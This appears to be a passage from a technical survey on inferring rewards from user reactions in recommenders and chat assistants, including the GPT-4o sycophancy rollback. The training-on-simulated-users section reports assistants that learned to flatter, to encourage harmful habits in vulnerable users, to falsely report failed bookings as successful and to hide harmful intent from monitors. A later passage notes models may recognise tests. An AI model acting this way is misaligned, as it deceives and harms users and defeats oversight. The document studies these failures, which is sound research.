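Users ignore most recommendations, so strong dislike can be as rare as strong approval. On production data, a version of the method with only two levels of satisfaction sometimes optimized for obviously negative reactions. Maghakian and colleagues therefore use three levels: satisfied ($r=1$), indifferent ($r=0$) and dissatisfied ($r=-1$).

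Their method trains a model to guess which item the system showed, given the user and her reaction. If a reaction makes some item more than twice as likely as it was beforehand, the user was not indifferent:

$$P(a\mid y,s)>2\,P(a\mid s)\;\Rightarrow\; r\neq0$$

This rule assumes that users are indifferent to more than half of randomly chosen items and that each user's reactions reveal her level of satisfaction without error. Real logs come from recommenders that choose better than at random, so the method reweights the records to imitate random choice.

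Suppose a system shows five videos equally often, and a user clicks the one she likes, skips the one she dislikes and doesn't react to the other three. When she doesn't react, the probability that any one of those three was the one shown is 1/3, only 1.67 times the original 1/5. A click or a skip raises the probability of the corresponding video from 1/5 to 1. The rule therefore detects both strong reactions but doesn't distinguish the good one from the bad one.

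To separate them, the method needs a signal that satisfied users never give, such as pressing a dislike button. Suppose this user presses it for 20% of the videos she dislikes and skips the rest. The method gives a strong reaction a reward of $-1/\alpha$ if it includes the signal and $+1$ if it doesn't, where $\alpha$ is how often the designers assume dissatisfied users give the signal. With $\alpha=0.2$, disliked videos get an average reward of $0.2\times(-5)+0.8\times1=-0.2$, below the 0 for ignored videos. But with $\alpha=0.5$, the average would be $0.2\times(-2)+0.8\times1=0.4$, and disliked videos would rank above ignored ones. The designers don't have to set a full table of weights by hand, but the results still depend on their choice of $\alpha$.

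### Tests of the personalised version

In one simulation, 100 artificial users reacted with 100 different words, and half the users gave the words opposite meanings from the other half. The method correctly sorted the users into two groups and the words into two groups. In another simulation, dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" only 20% of the time and skipped the rest of the time. The three-level version learned to satisfy them, while the two-level version alternated between pleasing and annoying them.

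A third simulation used 2016 Facebook posts from five American news outlets and treated each outlet's readers as one type of user. A policy that maximised comments increased dissatisfaction among three of the five types, and one that maximised emoji reactions favoured content that CBS and CNN readers disliked. The personalised method did consistently well for all five. However, the researchers inferred the "true" satisfaction from statistics about the posts and generated reactions that depended only on the reader's type and satisfaction, so the simulation met the method's main assumption by design. It also used the "angry" reaction as the sign of dissatisfaction, but a real reader may click "angry" on a report about corruption that she is glad to have read.

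The strongest evidence comes from a Microsoft system that recommends images to hundreds of millions of people. The table shows two comparisons from different periods, with 95% intervals in brackets. Values above 1 mean a reaction was more common than under the baseline.

| | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First comparison** | | | |
| Three levels | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
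| Two levels | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |
| **Second comparison** | | | |
| Three levels | 1.010 (1.000–1.020) | 1.026 (1.006–1.049) | 0.918 (0.890–0.955) |
| Reward for clicks only | 0.979 (0.968–0.990) | 0.959 (0.935–0.977) | 1.311 (1.234–1.348) |

The baseline in the first comparison was Microsoft's own policy, which used a reward that engineers had tuned by hand. The three-level version did about as well without access to that reward, which is a good result. AIhub's article says the three-level version also drew fewer negative reactions than Microsoft's policy, but its estimated dislikes were slightly higher, and the estimate is too imprecise to show whether it drew more or fewer.

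The paper describes the baseline in the second comparison as the policy that maximises clicks, yet it lists that policy separately with values other than 1. The two rows can still be usefully compared, and the three-level version drew 30% fewer dislikes and about 3% more clicks than the click policy.

In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) note that this algorithm has no theoretical guarantee. They give the first efficient algorithms for the same problem that have one.

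### Outcomes recorded for only some users

Some users state the outcome directly, for example by rating a film. HyPeR, the method of Takehi and colleagues, adds up three parts for each record, where $z$ stands for secondary signals such as viewing time:

$$\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,\hat q(s,a')\;+\;w\,\big[\hat q(s,a,z)-\hat q(s,a)\big]\;+\;\frac{o}{p(o\mid s)}\,w\,\big[r-\hat q(s,a,z)\big]$$

The first part is the predicted rating under the new policy. The second corrects the prediction using the secondary signals, and the third corrects it again using the actual rating, if there is one. Here $w$ is the importance weight, $o$ is 1 if the user leaves a rating and 0 otherwise, and $p(o\mid s)$ is the probability that a user in this situation leaves a rating. HyPeR uses the same three parts to estimate how a small change in the policy would change its value.

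Suppose the old and new policies always show the same film, so $w=1$. The film's predicted rating is 3. A viewer watches to the end, which raises the prediction to 4, and her true opinion is 4.5. If 20% of viewers leave ratings, the record contributes $3+1+0.5/0.2=6.5$ when she leaves one and $3+1=4$ when she doesn't. The average is $0.2\times6.5+0.8\times4=4.5$, which matches her true opinion. If the estimate ignored viewing time, the two values would be 10.5 and 3. Their average would still be 4.5, but they would be three times as far apart, so the estimate would need far more data.

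The estimate can be wrong if viewers' opinions affect whether they leave a rating. Suppose half of the viewers would rate the film 5 and half would rate it 1, and their viewing times are the same. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second leave ratings, the method will estimate an average of 4 instead of 3, however much data it has.

Takehi and colleagues tested HyPeR on simulated data and on KuaiRec, a data set from a video platform in which 1,411 users watched all 3,317 videos. The target was the share of each video that a user watched, and they hid 80% of these values at random. HyPeR clearly beat both a method that used only the visible targets and one that used only a secondary signal. In the simulations, when few targets were visible, giving the secondary signals some weight as goals of their own improved results on the target because it made training less noisy.

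KuaiRec was a favourable test, though. The researchers calculated two of the four secondary signals from the target: whether the user had watched at least twice the video's length, and whether she had watched less than half. A platform that lacked the target would lack these signals too. The researchers also hid values at random, which guaranteed that the data met the assumption real ratings are most likely to violate.

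### Who answers a survey

Samsung asked customers to rate its support chats. Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, report that 16.2% of them answered, and that 79.7% of those gave a neutral or positive rating. The researchers trained a model to predict ratings from the text and timing of a chat, then applied it to customers who had not answered. It predicted a neutral or positive rating for only 45.5% of them. The average over all customers is then

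$$0.162\times79.7\%+0.838\times45.5\%\approx51\%$$

so the survey overstates satisfaction by about 29 percentage points. The 45.5% is a prediction and may be wrong, because people who chat in the same way but skip the survey may feel differently. In general, the error is the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups. With the response rate of about 0.6% in *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), almost the whole difference becomes error.

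The usual remedy is to give more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues) did this for a large recommender at Google, where users answered about 2% of surveys and were more likely to respond when satisfied. The model predicts each user's chance of answering and weights their answer by the inverse of that chance, within limits. In a live test, unsatisfying experiences became less common overall, especially among users who seldom answered.

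Suppose 1,000 regular users are 80% satisfied and answer a survey 3% of the time, while 1,000 new users are 20% satisfied and answer 1% of the time. The survey gets 26 satisfied answers out of 40, or 65%, although the true figure is 50%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate recovers the true figure, $(24/0.03+2/0.01)/2000=50\%$. But if satisfied people answer three times as often as dissatisfied people within each group, weighting by group can't remove the resulting bias.

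The bias can also overstate dissatisfaction. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (Auerbach, 2025) examined a 2022 survey that a third of eligible US federal employees answered. Of these, 31% were not satisfied with their organisation, and weighting by characteristics such as age and agency raised the figure to 34%. But the share of dissatisfied answers fell from about 35% to 27% over the survey's six weeks. Auerbach explains the fall by assuming that dissatisfied employees were about twice as likely to answer on any given day, which left fewer of them among those yet to answer. On this assumption, only about 20% of all employees were dissatisfied, and weighting had moved the estimate in the wrong direction. The result depends on the ratio between the two groups' daily response rates staying roughly constant, which can't be checked for people who never answered.

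Randomised experiments don't solve the problem either, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with an old design and 60% with a new one, and that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to answer a survey about the old design. If the new design makes dissatisfied users half as likely to answer, its measured satisfaction will be 75%.

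Platforms still have good reason to use surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to a question about how well a video matched the user's interests, weighted to correct for non-response. When the model predicted a match, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the company's earlier rules. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. These improvements are large, but surveys measured them too, so any bias the weighting misses could affect both the training and the test.

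### Rewards that no observation reveals

All of these methods need some observation that depends on the reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent has no such observation. One of its two actions leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent observes the same thing in both states and has no information about which action is which.

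Suppose a hospital must choose between two drugs for unconscious patients. One relieves pain and the other does not, but every measurement, then or later, is the same for both. A policy that gives drug A with probability $p$ succeeds in a share $p$ of cases if A is the effective drug, and $1-p$ if B is. Even if the hospital knows exactly what it values and no mistake is irreversible, after a million patients it would know no more about which drug works than it did at the start.

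Kosoy's remedy is to allow only rewards that depend on observable consequences, so that some experiment can estimate them. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see the metal but doesn't know which is heavier until it weighs them. Kosoy proves that, if no mistake is permanent and some other conditions hold, an agent can learn to do almost as well as one that understood its environment from the start. The bound on its loss is larger when the experiments take longer. A tutor could use a delayed test as its experiment, and a recommender could use a survey if users' choice to respond did not depend on what they would say.

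A milder version of the problem appears when interaction-grounded learning covers several steps. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations and similar tasks in which the user reacts only at the end. The reaction may depend on the user, her satisfaction and the final state, but not on the earlier steps or the last action. In most final states, satisfaction must be rare enough when actions are chosen at random, and one action must stand out. For example, if the success probabilities of five actions add up to at most 1, the best action must succeed more than 25% of the time.

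In other final states, all actions are equally good, and users' reactions can't show how good they are. For example, a chat assistant may reach a state where it can only say "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee only if the designers supply the value of such states, and suggest it could be 0. The assistant should then attempt an answer whenever it has any chance of satisfying the user, whereas with a value of 0.3 it should admit ignorance unless that chance is above 30%.

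## Chat assistants trained on user reactions and conversation logs

A chat assistant's logs contain several kinds of user reaction. Some users press a button to rate the answer, some copy the text or leave, and some write a sentence explaining what was wrong. Developers want to train on these reactions because users supply them for free and in enormous numbers. In spring 2025, OpenAI added one of these kinds of reaction to ChatGPT's training and withdrew the resulting model within days.

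### What users leave behind

Every signal in such a log has an obvious reading and at least one other plausible reading.

| Signal | Obvious reading | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or heart | The answer was good | The answer was flattering, or the user was saying goodbye |
| Thumbs down | The answer was bad | The answer was right but unwelcome, or the assistant properly refused |
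| Rephrased question | The answer missed the point | The first question was unclear |
| Correction | The answer was wrong | The user is wrong, or has added a new requirement |
| Thanks | The task is done | Politeness, or praise for a harmful answer |
| Copied text | The answer was useful | The user wants to check it elsewhere |
| Abandoned chat | The user gave up | She had what she needed, or her phone rang |

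Users rarely give chat assistants clear praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Among messages after the first in each conversation, about 36% asked again with feedback and fewer than 2% expressed satisfaction. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,000 follow-ups from the same collection and counted 17% as negative feedback and 1% as positive. The 36% figure is higher than the 17% partly because Jin and colleagues also counted users who were just refining their request.

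A lack of reaction is hard to interpret because people react to some kinds of answers more than others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is in the habit of copying that kind of answer. Suppose 60% of users like the assistant's factual answers and half of those copy them, while 80% like its small talk and 5% of those copy it. Then 30% of users copy the factual answers and 4% copy the small talk, so a reward based on copying would favour factual answers even though more users liked the small talk.

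Wang and colleagues' method estimates liking and copying habits separately. They prove that it is right on average if it assigns the correct probability to each explanation of an uncopied answer. Copying rates alone can't supply those probabilities, because a rate of 30% also fits 50% of users liking the answer and 60% of those copying it. Something else in the model has to separate liking from copying habits. They tested the method on simulated copying generated from existing ratings, so the results don't show how well it works on real logs.

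### One answer or two

Chat assistants usually get their rewards through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company pays annotators to compare two answers to the same prompt, then trains a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict their choices. This training usually uses the same exponential model of choice as inverse reinforcement learning. Because both answers respond to the same prompt, an easy question or a cheerful topic can't make one look better than the other. Annotators also follow written guidelines and can take time to check facts. But they are judging someone else's conversation and may not know what that person needed.

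A user normally sees one answer, so her reaction reflects the topic and her mood as well as the answer. In the Meta study *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the missing comparison matters. They randomly discarded one answer from each annotated pair and trained a model to predict whether the remaining answer had been preferred. It ranked answers only 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs. This was an easy test, because random deletion keeps the share of preferred answers the same across topics. In a real log, users react more in some kinds of conversation than in others, so a reward model can score well by recognising those conversations.

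### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In April 2025 it prepared an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. The release began on April 24 and finished the next day.

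The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

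The model generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several worried about its tone. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

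The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to get more thumbs up should also get more of them in the test, whether it has become more useful or more flattering.

OpenAI was less sure about what had caused the sycophancy than about what it had changed, how it had tested the model and how the model behaved. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account of May 2 more cautiously gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have contributed in combination. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had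 probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Neither account reports a version trained without the thumbs data, which would have been the most direct test of that data's effect. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a company can release a flattering model because users approve of it, but weaker evidence that the thumbs data made the model flattering.

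OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it approves releases. It said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to the release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for some releases. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training. This is sensible, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as recommender platforms have found with return visits.

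### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported a controlled experiment of the kind missing from OpenAI's accounts, though with simulated users. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers retrained the assistant using the best- and worst-rated conversations as positive and negative examples, then repeated the process with new conversations.

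They chose four settings in which a harmful reply might earn a good rating.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives better ratings after trying it | Leave out the risks |
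| Politics | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, so training unsurprisingly produced it eventually. The more informative result is that this took only a few rounds, even though the assistant began with mostly harmless replies and explored only through random variation in its answers.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users vulnerable. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise those users and encourage them in this way, while giving everyone else sound advice.

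Suppose, as a simplification, that vulnerable users rate encouragement 1 and sound advice 0, and all other users do the opposite. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone sound advice gets an average rating of 0.98, and giving everyone encouragement gets 0.02. Giving vulnerable users encouragement and everyone else sound advice gets 1, so training favours it. This is only 0.02 higher than giving everyone sound advice, so a company that watches the average would hardly notice the change.

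The assistant could tell the groups apart because each conversation included a description of the user, and the descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so the assistant only needed some recognisable difference between the groups. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will grade it, so it can exploit weaknesses that annotators share but not those of a particular annotator.

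They tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the assistant remained harmful in the therapy setting. Its scores on safety benchmarks improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated the problem.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tested a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, as well as using the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to discourage the user instead, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in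 such weather. The filter was less likely to catch this behaviour.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the damage. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. This is expected because general test questions don't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. When the researchers let the model write private reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that looked only for openly bad intentions would have missed most cases.

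The experiments can't show how many real people would reward such replies, because the researchers designed the users' weaknesses. They also describe the advice setting as unrealistic, since the harmful choice always turns out well there. They repeated the training with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and saw the same pattern, but these models are also small by current standards. The incentive to give such replies should still carry over to real users, since it depends only on some users rewarding harmful replies and the model being able to recognise them.

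### Meta's "love" reaction

Han and colleagues trained an assistant on real reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot, who can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers selected a million messages so that 10% had hearts, and trained a small model to predict whether a message would get one. They then trained a larger assistant to maximise a mixture of this prediction and two rewards based on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each of the three versions then answered about a million real prompts.

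| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in hearts is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one person may have sent many of them.

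Han and colleagues write that heart reactions rose by up to 28% while helpfulness and safety held up, but the version with the 28% rise had the lowest helpfulness score, a loss they describe as 16%. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so that percentage means little, but helpfulness clearly fell. They prefer the version with the smaller weight.

The number of hearts went up partly because the assistant was recreating the moments when people give them. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive one. The heart model learned this pattern, and the assistant learned to say goodbye. Both trained versions ended their messages with a follow-up question only about half as often as the original. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the largest weight said goodbye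 each time.

Replies also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and expected it to improve only tone and style. It also penalised proper refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward.

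They had chosen hearts partly because hearts were correlated with return visits. If a new user's share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that hearts cause return visits. The trial's published results cover only reactions, not return visits. An assistant that ends conversations early could plausibly earn more hearts but fewer visits.

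The heart model did better as a forecasting tool. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them. But none of those versions had trained on the score, so the correlation does not show that the score stays reliable once an assistant is optimised for it.

### Feedback in users' own words

Written replies are more common than heart reactions and give more information. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, a 2024 paper, reports 101 cases of feedback in 300 conversations, and its automatic method extracted over 170,000 cases from a million. Researchers have since asked whether training on this feedback helps.

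Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. They therefore focused on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers to replace those that drew complaints, one from the original question alone and the other from the question and the complaint. They trained two small models on each set and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer requests from WildBench.

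| Training on new answers to WildChat users | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows them less closely.

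Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is good but the evaluation is flawed. They planted errors in 2,000 answers, for example by swapping a cause with its effect, and asked models to improve the answers with or without simulated feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors repaired from 86% to 96% for a strong model and from 43% to 78% for a weak one. On real conversations, the figures rose from 70% to 89% for the strong model and from 26% to 53% for the weak one.

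The researchers then looked at cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a language model to judge which answer was better. For the strong model's answers to real users, the judge chose the fixed one only 34% of the time. If language models judge these improvements so poorly, the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used may understate the value of feedback.

The argument is convincing for the planted errors, where human checks agreed well with the automatic verdicts on what had been fixed (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). For real conversations the kappa was only 0.24, so some of the answers judged fixed may not have been better. The study also did not train a model on the revised answers, and a complaint can improve one answer without teaching the model anything useful for other people. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that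 it should be vegan has not found a mistake in the recipe. By the researchers' count, only 48% of the real feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question.

Jin and colleagues did train on such revisions, and their results suggest that feedback helps but accounts for only part of the improvement. A language model judged answers from a small Llama model against ChatGPT's original answers. The Llama model won 32.5% of the time before training, 46.3% after training on answers rewritten without feedback, and 52.0% when the rewriting used feedback. About 70% of the gain therefore needed no feedback. In one comparison, the improvement was 23.4 points when an existing reward model filtered out poor examples, but 2.5 points without that filtering. In a human study, ten people preferred the trained model to the original in 73% of comparisons, but they did not compare it with the version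 trained without feedback.

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages, and a small number of bad labels greatly affected its safety. A language model sorted users' reactions into levels of satisfaction, which gave about 186,000 usable examples. In 572 cases, the user had complained about a refusal that the language model considered justified, so the researchers corrected the label. With these corrections, the reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time. Without them, the figure fell to 28.5%, while accuracy on harmless requests, where the assistant should answer, rose from 72% to 97%, because the model scored almost any answer above a refusal. On standard tests, the corrected model was comparable to reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, so the logs clearly contain useful information.

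Other methods skip the reward model. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, a paper from 2024, uses signals in users' follow-ups to improve the same model over successive rounds. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely a model is to write each word before and after it reads the user's next message. For word $y_i$ in an answer to conversation $x$, followed by message $o$, the training signal is

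$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the words before it. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the assistant adds an explanation, and she complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the first extra word from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is $\log0.1\approx-2.3$, and training makes that word less likely next time. A follow-up on a new topic changes the probabilities very little, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

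An 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly on all five main tests after training on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback. On one of the tests, AlpacaEval, its win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. When the model was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, its win rate rose to 50.7%, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

This method depends on how the model interprets the follow-up. If a user insists that a correct answer is false and the model tends to give in, training would teach it to abandon the correct answer before the user objects. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method doesn't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

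### Where the flattery comes from

Researchers disagree about how much human feedback contributes to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the usual explanation. If people prefer answers that agree with their beliefs, a reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training an assistant to maximise that score strengthens its tendency to agree. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

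*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that training on preferences plays a secondary role in sycophancy, most of which appears earlier, when models learn to predict text and then to imitate example answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference data sets and takes a middle position. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

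These findings are compatible if the early stages create a tendency that later rewards can strengthen or weaken. Text prediction probably doesn't explain the sudden change in GPT-4o, because OpenAI describes its updates as new rounds of later-stage training on a pretrained model. Those rounds include imitating example answers as well as rewards, so the thumbs data may not be the only cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also objects that the usual explanation shifts responsibility from developers to users. The objection is fair in the GPT-4o case, since OpenAI decided how much weight to give the thumbs data and whether to release the model.

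### How developers test newer models

Wizwand's scoreboard *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists a sycophancy prevalence of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering. The GPT-5 figures are much lower, but they come from a fixed set of prompts, which can miss behaviour that depends on who the user is.

OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on difficult requests from real traffic and from people deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Real requests are more likely to contain the personal details that general benchmarks leave out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. To find behaviour like that in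 the therapy experiment, testers would also have to ask the same question while varying what the model knows about the user, including its memory of earlier chats, and compare its advice.

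## How errors in an inferred reward change the learned policy

An error in an inferred reward can leave the learned policy unchanged or make it worse than the behaviour policy it was supposed to improve on. The outcome depends less on the size of the error than on which states and actions have the wrong reward and whether the algorithm can learn a policy that reaches them.

### A bound on the loss

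Suppose the inferred reward $\hat r$ never differs from the true reward $r$ by more than $e$, whatever the situation and action. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. Replacing one reward with the other changes this return by at most $e$ at the first step, $\gamma e$ at the second, and so on:

$$|J_r(\pi)-J_{\hat r}(\pi)|\le e+\gamma e+\gamma^2e+\dots=\frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

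Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best one for the inferred reward. The true loss from using $\hat\pi$ has three parts:

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)=\big[J_r(\pi^*)-J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)-J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)-J_r(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The outer brackets are at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ each. The middle one is never positive, because no policy beats $\hat\pi$ under the inferred reward. The loss is therefore at most

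$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $e=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is $0.2/0.01=20$. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so an error of 0.1 at each step can reduce the return by up to a fifth of that maximum.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose one action has a true reward of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the inferred reward is 0.5 for both. A learner that chooses the second action loses 0.2 at every step, or 20 in total. If both inferred rewards were 0.1 too high instead, the learner would lose nothing.

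*The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) uses this tolerance. Its algorithm can add random noise to the rewards to separate the best policy from near-ties. One version limits the noise to $(1-\gamma)/2n$, where $n$ is the number of samples for each action in each situation. By the bound, this noise lowers the learned policy's value by at most $1/n$.

The guarantee is usually too weak to help when the records are of people. With $\gamma=0.9$, a tutor that makes ten decisions could lose up to $2\times0.1\times6.5=1.3$ from an error of 0.1 in each step's reward, whereas the best policy in the HOPE trial produced an average learning gain of only 0.167. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.01 would require step rewards accurate to within 0.0008, and nobody can check that accuracy when the log doesn't contain the true step rewards.

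### Why average accuracy is not enough

The bound depends on the largest error anywhere in the inferred reward. At best, researchers can usually measure the average error on logged data, which may be tiny even when the largest error is huge. Suppose doctors choose among three drugs at every step, and the inferred reward is exactly right for two of them.

| Drug | Share of logged decisions | True reward | Inferred reward |
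|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Older | 49.9% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The best policy for the inferred reward always gives the rare drug. Its true return is 0, compared with 60 for the standard drug and about 50 for the doctors. This happens even though the average error in the log is 0.001 and the inferred and true rewards have a correlation of 0.95. Putting 0.001 into the bound would give a maximum loss of 0.2, which is far too low.

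The average error in the log was misleading because the new policy chooses the rare drug a thousand times as often as the doctors did. If the new policy takes each action in each situation at most $C$ times as often as the doctors did, its average error can be up to $C$ times the logged one, here $1{,}000\times0.001=1$. The same coverage number, $C$, appears in Jia and colleagues' result on fitting step rewards to totals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise argues that a chat assistant's reward model has to be reliable on the answers that optimisation will favour, which may be unlike the ones people rated.

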